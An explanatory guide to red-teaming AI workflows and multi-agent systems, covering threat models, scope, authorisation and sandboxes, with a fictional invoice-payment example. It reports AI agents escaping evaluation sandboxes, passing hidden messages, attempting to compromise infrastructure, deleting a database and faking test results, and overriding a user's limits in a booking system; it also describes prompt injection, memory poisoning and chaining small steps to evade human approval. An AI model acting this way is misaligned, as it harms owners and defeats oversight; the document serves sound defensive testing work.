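# Red-team assessment of multi-agent and workflow-based AI systems: threat models, scope, authorisation and isolated test environments

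## What does a red-team assessment of an AI workflow or multi-agent system examine?

A red-team assessment is a planned attempt to make a system fail as an adversary or an accident might. The system's owner authorises it in advance and uses the results to fix weaknesses before someone else finds them. Organisations now run such assessments on systems in which AI models open emails, query databases, change records and prepare payments.

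Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy, and to Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought it to computer security in the 1980s, and it became common in AI only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

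### The systems under test

These systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions over several steps by using tools. A tool is any software the model can call on, such as a browser, a database or a payment service. The agent works in a loop. The model specifies an action, ordinary software performs it and returns the result as text, and the model chooses the next action, until it finishes the task or reaches a step limit. Many agents also have a memory, a store of information that outlasts a single step. Some memories are deleted when the task ends, but others persist, so something the agent stored in March can affect how it handles a document in June.

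An AI workflow is a fixed or partly fixed sequence of steps in which an AI model or agent does at least one step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes workflows, where the developer's code determines the next step, from agents, where the model does. Real systems often mix the two. A tester can read a workflow's steps from its code, but not an agent's. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, warns that the same request can produce different sequences of tool calls on different runs, so a single run without problems proves little.

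A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass messages, tasks or data to one another. Often one agent, the orchestrator, breaks a task into parts, assigns each part to another agent and combines the results. In the design that *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) examines, only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system. In a financial underwriting example from *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a planning component assigns data extraction and credit scoring to different worker agents. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), which builds on a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, distinguishes between two other recurring roles. Executors carry out actions, and verifiers judge other agents' output without altering it.

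For an attacker, the main difference between these systems and older software is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text placed in the material it reads as an instruction. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it often fails to tell them apart, as Microsoft's internal red team notes in Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Such text can arrive in an email, a web page, a database record or a message from another agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a phishing email that leads a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malicious software. Roitman adds that a chatbot's exposure is mostly limited to what its user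 types, while an agent may process dozens of tool results in one task, any of which an outsider might control.

### How it differs from a penetration test and a benchmark

People use "penetration testing" and "red teaming" loosely, and the official definitions overlap. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists several definitions. In the most common one, assessors "attempt to circumvent or defeat the security features" of a system. For a red team, Rapid7's *What is Red Teaming?* quotes NIST's description of a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". A red-team assessment therefore starts from an adversary and its goal, whereas a penetration test starts from the defences. The red team may go through staff and procedures as well as software, and may also test whether anyone notices the attack. Another definition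 in the NIST entry blurs this distinction, because it has penetration testers mimic real attacks and look for combinations of weaknesses. *Penetration Testing vs. Red Teaming*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, adds that the results are judged differently, with a red team succeeding when the organisation puts its advice to use, regardless of how many vulnerabilities the team found.

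A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring. It gives comparable numbers for two systems, or for one system at two dates, but it covers only the harms its makers had already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking on this basis. They argue that when a model shows a new ability, no existing test set measures the harm that might come with it, so a red team has to explore before anyone can measure. *Reality Check* (2025) makes the related point that red teaming can simulate real-world use, unlike a static benchmark. Red-team results are harder to compare, however, because two teams with different people and amounts of time will probably find different things. A short list of findings may mean that the system is sound or that the team was hurried.

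Microsoft's team plays both hostile users and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, which is why the definition of a red-team assessment covers accidents as well as adversaries.

### Why testers examine whole sequences of actions

A chatbot's failure immediately produces only faulty text, but an agent can also make harmful changes to the systems it can access. In a notice of 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not approved and which it could not reverse. No attacker was involved, and a tester who checked only whether the user got the booking would have passed the assistant.

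Older testing methods, as *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes them, check whether an agent's reply complies with an unsafe request or refuses it. Newer ones examine the transcript, which is the complete record of the agent's messages, written reasoning and tool calls during one run.

The more difficult problem is that every entry in a transcript can look harmless. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines safety drift as a run in which every action passes a safety check in its immediate context, but the run as a whole violates a safety rule. A run is a sequence of actions and observations, typically 2 to 25 steps long in the paper's experiments. In the paper's two-step example, reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe, but an agent that reads a document containing passwords and then sends an email may have leaked them.

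*SafetyDrift* concludes that a monitor which judges each step separately cannot detect this. That conclusion follows from the definition and applies only to monitors that lack the history. A check that has access to what the agent has just read when the agent sends something has the information it needs, but experiments must test whether it uses that information well.

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 test cases in which tool calls that appear harmless in isolation combine into a harmful operation. The eight agents they tested carried out the operation in 91.2% of attempts on average. That figure is for a simulated attacker who knew all the tools and data in the environment, and attackers without that knowledge did substantially worse. The agents also included GPT-4.1, now an old model, so the percentage should not be assumed to apply to current models.

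Evidence from deployed systems supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of red-team work against agents in use. The failure that testers exploited most consistently was bypass of human approval. One method was to chain small escalations so that no single step clearly called for review, even though the combined outcome did. Detecting such a chain requires analysing the whole session, which most of the systems could not do. The post describes frequencies in words such as "very high" rather than counts, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is.

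Assessments need to examine sequences of steps because an early error can cause harm much later, even without an attacker. An agent that misreads a figure at the second step may do nothing visibly wrong until the ninth. For release decisions in high-risk settings, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore assesses harm over a whole episode, such as a completed workflow. It also recommends reporting step-level violations, which show where a failure began, and warns that a system can look safe on average while still producing rare, catastrophic sequences. Failures are harder to trace when several agents are involved. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, agents with narrow roles approve payments together, and after an erroneous payment nobody can easily determine which component or design choice caused it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*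 (2025) tells security teams to test single model behaviours, full workflows and the dependencies between agents.

### Agents as targets and agents as attackers

The phrase "AI red teaming" covers two exercises. In a red-team assessment of an AI workflow or multi-agent system, testers try to mislead the agents and report how the system responds. In a capability evaluation, evaluators use the agent as the attacker, placing it in a practice network and measuring what it can do, for example whether it can break in. They may use reduced safeguards, meaning they switch off the public model's filters, because those filters would hide the ability they want to measure.

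Red-team assessments are easily confused with capability evaluations. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners lists capability evaluations under one heading and then, under "red teaming", recommends probing agents for unexpected abilities. Testers also use AI as a tool. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* describes platforms on which an automated attacker works against the agents under test, and *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) studies systems built for attacking, in which an orchestrator directs workers in separate software containers. That paper also draws up a threat model for the attacking systems themselves, so a program built to attack can also be a target. The distinction depends on which system's performance the results describe. If an AI attacker sends misleading emails to a company's agents and the report is about the company's agents,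 it is a red-team assessment.

Red-team tests need a defined scope, permission and isolation whether the AI agent is the target or the attacker. If a target agent has access to real accounts and records, a successful attack on the live system does real damage. An attacking agent may escape its practice network and attack someone else's, as happened in 2026 when agents under test reached real organisations.

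### An example: the invoice workflow

A fictional company receives supplier invoices by email and uses three agents to handle them. Code starts the agents in a fixed order, so there is no orchestrator, but each agent chooses its own actions within its step. The system is both an AI workflow and a multi-agent system.

| Part | What it receives | What it does and passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Reader agent | Emails and attachments from the supplier mailbox | Extracts the supplier's name, bank account, amount and invoice number, and sends them to the checker agent as a record |
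| Checker agent | The reader agent's record and the matching entry in the supplier database | Compares the two; sends matching records to the payer agent and the rest to a member of staff |
| Payer agent | Records that the checker agent has passed | Prepares a payment in the payment system and writes a short summary of it |
| Human approver | Prepared payments above a set sum, with the payer agent's summary | Approves or rejects each payment |

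Payments at or below the set sum go out without human approval. Purchasing staff maintain the supplier database, which the checker agent can read but not change. The checker agent also keeps notes in its memory on earlier queries about each supplier. In the OWASP extension's terms, the checker agent is a verifier and the payer agent is an executor.

### The order of work

An assessment of the invoice workflow, or of any similar system, goes through six stages.

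1. The team draws up a threat model, a written account of what it wants to protect, from whom or what, through which entry points, and with what harm if protection fails. The account marks each trust boundary, a point where data or instructions pass between parts that should not trust each other equally. The supplier mailbox is one.
2. The team and the owner agree the scope: the systems, data, actions and times that the assessment may touch, and those it may not.
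3. Those with the authority to permit the work sign the rules of engagement, the document that records the scope, the permitted actions, the contacts, the conditions for stopping and the handling of findings.
4. Engineers build an isolated test environment, or sandbox. This is a separate copy or simulation of the system from which nothing can reach third parties or production, the live system with real users and data. They look in particular for outbound access, meaning any path, direct or through a shared service, by which the environment can reach other networks.
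5. Testers run the attacks and the ordinary tasks that the threat model calls for, and keep the transcripts.
6. The team reports what failed and how often. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the tested failure occurred, under a stated definition of success.

Some published procedures don't spell out the steps in the middle of this list. Roitman's five-step process goes straight from the threat model to automated attacks, which works only if someone has already settled scope, permission and environment. The report has to lead to repairs. Majumdar and colleagues warn that without a process for tracking findings, fixing them and checking the fixes, red teaming is only for show. Roitman proposes turning each successful attack into an automatic test that every later version must pass, because a system that held up at launch may fail after a change of model.

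## What does a threat model contain, and how does it direct the tests?

Testers use a threat model to decide where to attack and what would count as a serious failure. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents, presents threat modelling as four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the work was good enough. A red-team assessment supplies evidence on the last question, but only if someone has written down what could go wrong. Leath and Huang (2026) write in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that the security teams they talk to have agents in production without matching threat models, though this is an impression from conversations and not a survey.

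### The parts of a threat model

**Assets** are the things the owner wants to protect. In the invoice workflow, they include money, the suppliers' bank details, the agents' passwords, the checker agent's memory and the logs. OWASP treats untraceable actions as a separate threat because investigators cannot trace a fraudulent payment that was never logged. The list of assets determines what testers inspect after an attack. If the asset is money, they have to check the payment system, because the agent's account of what it did may be wrong.

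A threat model should describe each **adversary's** goal and, above all, their access: what they can send, read or change, and what they know about the system. A stranger who can only email the company has far less access than a purchasing clerk who can edit the supplier database. The choice of adversary affects both the tests and their results, and the *STAC* experiments showed that a success rate means little without a description of what the attacker knew. Some threats have no adversary. For example, OWASP includes agents that cause harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Testers look for this by giving agents ordinary tasks under awkward conditions, such as processing an invoice with an unreadable total.

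**Entry points** are the places where an adversary's material gets into the system. They include the supplier mailbox, the supplier database, the checker agent's notes and the software components developers used to build the agents. Testers put their test material at the entry points that the chosen adversary can reach. They can write a false note directly into the checker agent's memory to learn what such a note would do, but they have to start from the mailbox to learn whether an outsider could plant one.

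**Trust boundaries** can be easy to miss. The reader agent and the checker agent both belong to the company, but the reader agent's record contains text that an outsider wrote. A common failure at a boundary is the confused deputy, in which an attacker tricks a program into using authority that the attacker lacks on the attacker's behalf. In OWASP's example, an agent has permission to query a database, and an attacker gets it to run queries that the attacker could not run alone. At each boundary, testers ask whether the receiving part checks its input and how much authority an attacker would gain if it did not.

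**Harms** determine which tests come first. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) has teams rate each threat by likelihood and impact, and testers with limited time start with the highest-rated threats. A precise description of a harm also defines what counts as a successful attack. Testers may disagree about whether an agent "was misled", but they can check whether the payment system contains a payment to an account that is not in the supplier database.

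**Assumptions** are what the team takes for granted. The owner of the invoice workflow assumes that staff keep the supplier database accurate, that approvers read the summaries, and that payments below the set sum are too small to matter. The last assumption fails if someone can trigger many small payments. Assumptions are easy to leave unwritten, and then nobody tests them. Once they are written down, the team can test each one or report it as untested.

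### The public frameworks

A team can start from public lists of threats. Older methods such as Microsoft's STRIDE still work for the ordinary software around an agent. STRIDE sorts threats into six kinds, including spoofing and tampering. Huang reviews six of the older methods and finds that none deals adequately with agents' unpredictable choices or interactions between agents. He was introducing his own framework, so he had a reason to look for gaps, but OWASP also says that the established methods need extending for AI.

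#### MAESTRO

Huang's framework, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models, the AI models on which developers build the agents
2. data operations, which store and prepare the agents' data
3. agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents
4. deployment and infrastructure, such as cloud servers
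5. evaluation and observability, the tools that monitor the agents
6. security and compliance, which cuts across all the other layers
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents deal with users and other applications

The team first describes its system layer by layer and lists the threats to each layer. It then looks for threats that cross layers, rates all the threats, plans defences and keeps monitoring. The search across layers matters most for a red team. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure, uses that access to put false data into the agent's data store, and corrupts the next update of the model. Testers who examined each layer separately might report three moderate weaknesses and miss the attack that combines them.

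Only the first version of MAESTRO has seven layers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released on 22 June 2026 and open for peer review, has ten. The Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) groups these into three domains: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3); agency, environment and execution (4 to 7); and governance and accountability (8 to 10). A threat model that refers to a MAESTRO layer by number should therefore name the version.

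#### OWASP's lists and guide

OWASP's catalogue, now at version 1.1, contains 17 threats that are new with agents or take a new form in them. OWASP chose not to follow MAESTRO, reasoning that a formal method can put newcomers off and that MAESTRO also covers traditional software and machine-learning threats, which OWASP treats elsewhere. It advises organisations to choose a method that suits them.

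The reader works through the catalogue by answering six questions: whether the agent decides its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs people in order to work, and interacts with other agents. Each "yes" points to a group of threats. A simple agent without memory or partner agents lets the reader remove much of the list. Every answer is yes for the invoice workflow, so the list stays the same and the team has to rely on its ranking of harms.

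OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies the catalogue to systems of several agents. It predates version 1.1 of the catalogue by eight months, so a team that uses it should check the newer version as well. A playbook based on the guide presents MAESTRO, in its *Overview*, as a complement to OWASP's threats. MAESTRO's layers identify the parts of a system to examine, and the catalogue lists the threats to look for. The playbook's *Case Studies* include an expense-reimbursement system with one agent and a human reviewer, which is close to the invoice workflow. The case studies are plausible scenarios, not reports of incidents, so a team can use them as templates but not as evidence of how often such incidents happen.

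The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a shorter list of the risks its contributors consider most critical. OWASP (2025) published the current edition, labelled 2026, on 9 December 2025 and describes it as a starting point. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

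A threat model has to describe the whole path from entry point to harm, because a category name alone does not tell a tester what to test. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, say that OWASP synchronised the catalogue with the Top 10, yet the two classify two incidents differently. In one incident, an attacker slipped a destructive instruction into an update of Amazon's coding agent Q, but the instruction did not work as intended. In the other, Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the loss. The catalogue puts both under supply-chain attacks, whereas the Top 10 gives Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse and Replit as an example of a rogue agent. Both classifications of Amazon Q are defensible, because one describes how the instruction got in and the other what it was meant to do.

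#### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS organises attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are their aims at each stage of an attack, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the release of May 2026. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, and the two new ones cover gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it.

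One ATLAS case study describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, used the copy to find inputs that the model handled badly, and then got the real model to approve requests it should have refused. Because ATLAS lists the steps of each attack in order, a tester can ask at each step whether the organisation would have noticed.

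MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so a threat model should cite the release it used. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a recent project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and expanded the coverage of agents. Users can also now filter techniques by maturity, which helps a team with little time prioritise established threats over emerging ones. MITRE (2026) applied ATLAS to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. These are good candidates for early tests because a defence that works against one of them can stop several attacks.

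The frameworks also rest on different kinds of evidence. CyberDefenders reports that every technique in ATLAS has published research or a documented incident behind it. OWASP's catalogue mixes real incidents with invented scenarios. ATLAS is therefore better for judging whether attackers already use a method, and OWASP's catalogue is better for finding threats a team has not considered.

#### Messages, memory and permissions

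The table compares how MAESTRO and OWASP's two lists treat messages between agents, shared memory and permissions delegated by a person or another agent. The entries for the Top 10 follow the short definitions in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

| Framework | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Delegated permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO, first version | Attackers who intercept messages or pose as an agent | No separate entry; the nearest are data tampering and data poisoning | Privilege escalation; control of lower agents through a higher one |
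| OWASP catalogue, version 1.1 | False information in agents' channels; abuse of the protocols that connect agents | Memory poisoning, including memory that several users or agents share | Inherited permissions; requests that gain authority as agents pass them on |
| OWASP Top 10, 2026 edition | Unprotected messages that allow spoofing | Poisoned memory that influences later behaviour | Reuse, escalation or leaking of inherited credentials |

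OWASP's catalogue is the most specific. In one of its scenarios, an attacker plants a false refund policy in a memory that several customer-service agents share, and they all begin to apply it. In another, an attacker sends a request back and forth between agents until one grants it, assuming another has already checked it. ATLAS covers permissions from the intruder's side. The techniques in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include taking credentials from an agent's configuration and sending data out through its tools. These techniques describe what an attacker does with one agent's access, so OWASP's catalogue is more useful for testing trust between two agents.

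A threat model can expose the limits of some recommended defences. OWASP recommends authenticating messages between agents, which would stop an impostor from sending the checker agent a false record. Authentication would not help if the genuine reader agent had copied a fraudster's account number from a forged invoice, because it confirms who sent a message, not whether the contents are true.

### A threat model for the invoice workflow

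A short version for the invoice workflow might have four entries.

| Asset | Entry point | Trust boundary | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company money | Emails and attachments in the supplier mailbox | Between the mailbox and the reader agent, and again between the reader agent and the checker agent | The company pays a fraudster |
| Suppliers' bank details | Changes that purchasing staff make to the database | Between the database and the checker agent | A false account passes the comparison |
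| The checker agent's memory | Queries about earlier invoices | Between one supplier's case and the next | One false note affects many later payments |
| Human approval | The payer agent's summary | Between the payer agent and the approver | The approver accepts a payment that the summary misdescribes |

Three test questions follow from it.

1. If an invoice claims that a supplier's bank account has changed, does the checker agent still compare the account with the database, or does it accept the claim?
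2. Can something that the checker agent noted during one supplier's query change how it handles a different supplier's invoice?
3. When the payer agent's summary does not match the prepared payment, does the approver have enough information to notice, and does the approver notice?

For the first question, the attacker is an outsider with only an email account, and a payment to the wrong account would count as a failure. The second needs at least two invoices, some time apart, so a test that resets the system after every invoice cannot answer it. The third needs human participants because it partly tests a person's attention. OWASP describes a similar fraud, in which an attacker misleads a business assistant into replacing a supplier's bank details, and an employee who trusts the assistant makes the transfer.

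None of the three questions covers the bank details in the database. To test those, someone would have to play a dishonest or careless member of the purchasing staff. If the owner does not want that, the team should record the accuracy of the database as an untested assumption.

### A second threat model, for the exercise itself

A test can also do harm, so the team needs another threat model for the test itself. It has the same parts, but the agents under test and the testers' own tools take the adversary's place. The assets are whatever lies outside the test, such as the live payment system, the company's bank account and real suppliers who might receive false emails. The entry points become exits, which are any routes by which an action in the test could affect something real, such as the payer agent's connection to the live payment system in the invoice workflow.

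A test environment needs a threat model even if its companies are invented and it contains no real data worth stealing. The risk depends on what the agent can reach and do from inside the environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents in such environments had reached real organisations, and concludes that advanced agents are "a substantial threat on their own" even without access to sensitive information.

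In its technical report on a separate incident that year, OpenAI says organisations should assume that models may find unknown vulnerabilities and attack the systems meant to contain them. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake, while OpenAI's agents broke out through a flaw that nobody knew about. A team therefore has to verify that no exit exists, and also plan for a verified barrier to fail. OpenAI adds that agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor separately. Its own agents had left one another messages in an internal software service, so the second threat model should not treat parallel test runs as independent.

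Both incidents happened during capability evaluations, in which the agents had instructions to break into something. An invoice agent has no such instructions and may cause less trouble, but an agent with an office task can still attempt a break-in. OpenAI describes one that had to complete a spreadsheet during a training run in May 2026. It could not open the linked files because it had no internet access, so it tried and failed to compromise an internal service to get them. In its evaluation, OpenAI also found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public product. The second threat model can probably be shorter for an invoice agent that runs on a released model with its usual safeguards, but the team still has to write one.

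### Failures that nobody foresaw

A threat model contains only what its writers thought of, so critics can fairly object that it will miss the worst failures. OpenAI's incident supports this objection. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It names the risks of uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of what a model does on the network, but not the risk of agents passing messages through a service for installing software. Public frameworks reduce this problem but do not remove it, because they too contain only what someone has already seen or imagined.

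To find failures that the threat model missed, teams can add open-ended exploration to the planned tests, in line with Bullwinkel and colleagues' case for exploring before measuring. Testers get time without an assigned threat and use the system in ways that nobody listed. With the invoice workflow, they might send duplicate invoices and credit notes, or run a simulated month of business and read the transcripts for anything strange. The team adds any failures they find to the threat model.

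Exploration cannot replace the planned tests. It has no checklist, so nobody can say how much of the system it covered, and testers who follow their curiosity may never try a dull but expensive failure such as a wrong digit in an account number. It also makes the second threat model harder to write, because nobody can list in advance everything that an exploring tester, or an agent responding to one, will touch. The barriers around the test must therefore contain unplanned actions too.

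## How does a team decide what is in scope?

A scope document lists what testers may touch, what they may do to it and when they must stop. Some guides put this step before the threat model. For example, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* starts with objectives and scope and identifies threats two steps later. In practice a team sets scope twice, first when it chooses an application to test and again after drawing up the threat model, when it decides which parts of the application testers may touch. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) gives priority to testing applications that handle sensitive data or trigger business actions, and the invoice workflow does both.

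The team works out the detailed scope from the entries in the threat model. *GreyZone* (2026), which examines automated red-teaming services, uses the term "attack objective" for a harm to be tested and "attack surface" for the entry points. To test whether a forged invoice leads to a payment, the team also has to include everything between the supplier mailbox and the payment, because the checker agent may stop an attack that the reader agent lets through.

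A threat model also shows what testers can leave alone. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tests agents that use business services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Its adversary can influence the content that a service returns, but not the user's request or the agent's instructions, code, model or tool definitions. A team with that threat model has no reason to let testers edit the agent's code.

### The component inventory

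The team lists every agent, tool, credential, data store, message channel and outside service. It marks each one as in scope, out of scope or replaced by a stand-in that behaves like the real component.

| Kind | Component of the invoice workflow | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Reader, checker and payer agents | In scope |
| Tools | Functions that read the mailbox, query the supplier database and prepare payments | In scope |
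| Credentials | The agents' passwords for the mailbox, database and payment system | Stand-in: passwords that work only in the test environment |
| Data stores | Supplier database | Stand-in: a copy with invented suppliers |
| Data stores | The checker agent's memory, and the logs | In scope, starting empty |
| Message channels | Records that pass between agents, and the payer agent's summary | In scope |
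| Message channels | Supplier mailbox | Stand-in: a test mailbox |
| Outside services | Payment system, which the company rents from a payment provider | Stand-in: a simulation that records payments but moves no money |
| Outside services | The AI company's service that runs the agents' model | Out of scope as a target, but the agents use it normally |

The last row is awkward because the agents have to use the real model service, even though testers are not allowed to attack it. Using a stand-in for the model would change the system being tested.

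Design documents may not mention every component. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* describes two ways to map an agent's actions before testing: reading the code and analysing logs from earlier runs. Logs show only what the agents have already done, so they can miss a tool no agent has used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore includes a phase in which testers compare what an agent can do with what its developers declared, looking for undeclared tools and unexpected combinations. If testers discover that the payer agent can also send emails, the team has to add that tool to the inventory and mark it before continuing.

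Stand-ins make tests safer and easier to compare. *AgentRedBench* uses mock versions of the business services so that conditions are the same for every model. However, a stand-in has only the behaviour that its builders copied. A test overstates the damage if the stand-in accepts a transfer to a new account that the real payment provider would block, and it misses a real weakness if the stand-in blocks a transfer that the provider would accept.

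### Permitted actions, accounts and limits

A scope needs more than a list of systems, because a system may be safe to read but dangerous to change. OWASP's guide says the scope should also define the types of test and the excluded activities. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, testers probe four kinds of limit on an agent: authority, data, resources and time. These four are also a useful checklist for setting limits on the testers.

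Using test accounts helps keep the inventory's marks accurate. If the payer agent still has a working password for the real payment system, it may be able to pay out real money even though the team has marked that system as replaced.

The scope needs an agreed period for the whole exercise, so that security staff know when strange activity may be part of a test. It also needs a limit on each run, in minutes, steps or money, to stop an agent that repeats itself endlessly. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, a 2026 standard for AI systems that carry out penetration tests, includes a requirement on time zones. Without an agreed time zone, a test that the team planned for the night could start during another office's working day.

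Stop conditions should describe observable events. For example, software can check the condition "stop if a message goes to an address outside the test mailbox". A vague condition such as "stop if anything goes wrong" leaves the decision to a tester who may want to finish. The team later copies all these terms into the rules of engagement for signature.

### Levels of testing

A team can test one component, one agent, a handoff between agents or the whole workflow.

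| Level | Example from the invoice workflow | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single component | Send malformed supplier names to the database query tool | Little time; software can do most of it | Whether an agent would ever send such a name |
| Single agent | Give the checker agent prepared records, some with the wrong bank account | One working agent, its tools or stand-ins, and repeated runs | Whether the reader agent would produce such records |
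| Handoff | Replace the reader agent with one that sends false records, and observe the checker agent | Control of the channel between the agents | Whether an outsider could cause the false records |
| Whole workflow | Email an invoice to the test mailbox and inspect the payment system | A nearly complete copy of the system, realistic invoices, and time to read transcripts | Which agent failed, unless testers record every step |

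Component tests are sometimes better as well as cheaper. For a filter that blocks harmful text, OWASP suggests testing with hand-written examples, which may be quicker than getting a model to produce harmful text. But good results on component tests are weak evidence about agents. OWASP recommends PyRIT, Microsoft's free testing tool, for finding weaknesses in language models, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* finds that it does not itself run agents, call tools or check whether a system enforces its limits. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, PyRIT can score an agent's tool calls instead of its text, so it can still help a team that supplies a running agent.

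*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests testing handoffs by inserting a faulty or hostile agent into the group to see whether the failure spreads. Agents can interact in so many ways that waiting for a rare failure in normal operation is impractical. However, the test does not measure how often the fault would arise on its own.

Whole-workflow tests give the most direct evidence about harm. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that they matter especially for agents because correct behaviour often depends on how agents, tools, memory and outside services work together. This dependence also makes the tests resource-intensive, because testers need a realistic environment and must check side effects such as changed database entries, and the result may differ from run to run.

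A whole-workflow test can also be hard to interpret. If a forged invoice does not lead to a payment, the reader agent may have dropped the false account number or the checker agent may have caught it. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, address this by placing probes inside a complete workflow, NVIDIA's AI-Q research assistant. Some probes insert attack material at a chosen point, and others measure its effects. This lets testers examine each stage separately, but it requires detailed recording and many runs. The team published records of 10,796 runs for this system.

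### Depth against coverage

Suppose the team can run the whole invoice workflow 100 times. It could try 20 attacks five times each, or five attacks 20 times each. If an attack succeeds in 10% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five runs and 88% for 20. The broader plan covers four times as many attacks but would probably miss any given attack that succeeds this rarely.

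OWASP's guide recommends repeated attempts and gives the example of flagging a weakness when an attack works after 15 tries. Fifteen runs have a 79% chance of revealing an attack that succeeds 10% of the time, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that succeeds 1% of the time. A 14% chance may be too low if one success could cost the company a large payment.

Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted measure of how much agent testing is enough, and that developers rely on judgements specific to each project. Developers' own tests are unlikely to fill gaps in the red team's coverage, because only about 7–8% of tests in the open-source agent projects that Huo and colleagues cite address security, performance, privacy and similar requirements.

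A team can save money by testing the parts broadly and cheaply, then using the results to choose a few expensive tests of the whole workflow. OWASP recommends this approach, but it can lead the team to overlook faults that no single part has. Majumdar and colleagues point out that some vulnerabilities emerge only when several agents coordinate. The team should therefore reserve some whole-workflow runs for attacks that every part resisted when tested alone.

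### What the public guides prescribe

The Cloud Security Alliance released its guide for experienced testers on 28 May 2025. The lead author, Huang, also created MAESTRO. The guide leaves threat modelling to MAESTRO and does not rank risks, so a team needs its own threat model before it can choose among the guide's 12 categories. The table describes what each category checks and where it applies to the invoice workflow.

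| Category | What testers check | In the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and control hijacking | Whether an agent obeys unauthorised commands or keeps temporary permissions after a task | The payer agent's permission to prepare payments |
| Checker out of the loop | Whether a person or automated checker learns of a problem in time to intervene | The human approver |
| Critical system interaction | Whether an agent can operate equipment or essential software unsafely | The payment system |
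| Goal and instruction manipulation | Whether someone can change what an agent is trying to achieve | Invoice text that the reader agent processes |
| Hallucination exploitation | Whether facts that an agent invents lead to wrong decisions | An invoice with an unreadable total |
| Impact chain and blast radius | How far damage spreads from one compromised agent | The path from the reader agent to a payment |
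| Knowledge base poisoning | Whether false training or reference data changes decisions, and whether staff can undo it | The supplier database |
| Memory and context manipulation | Whether information leaks between sessions or false context persists | The checker agent's memory |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Whether attackers can abuse the communication and trust between agents | Records that pass between agents |
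| Resource and service exhaustion | How the system copes when computing power, memory or service quotas run out | A flood of invoices |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Whether tampered software or outside services can get in | The toolkit that developers used to build the agents |
| Untraceability | Whether investigators can trace each action to a responsible person or system | The logs |

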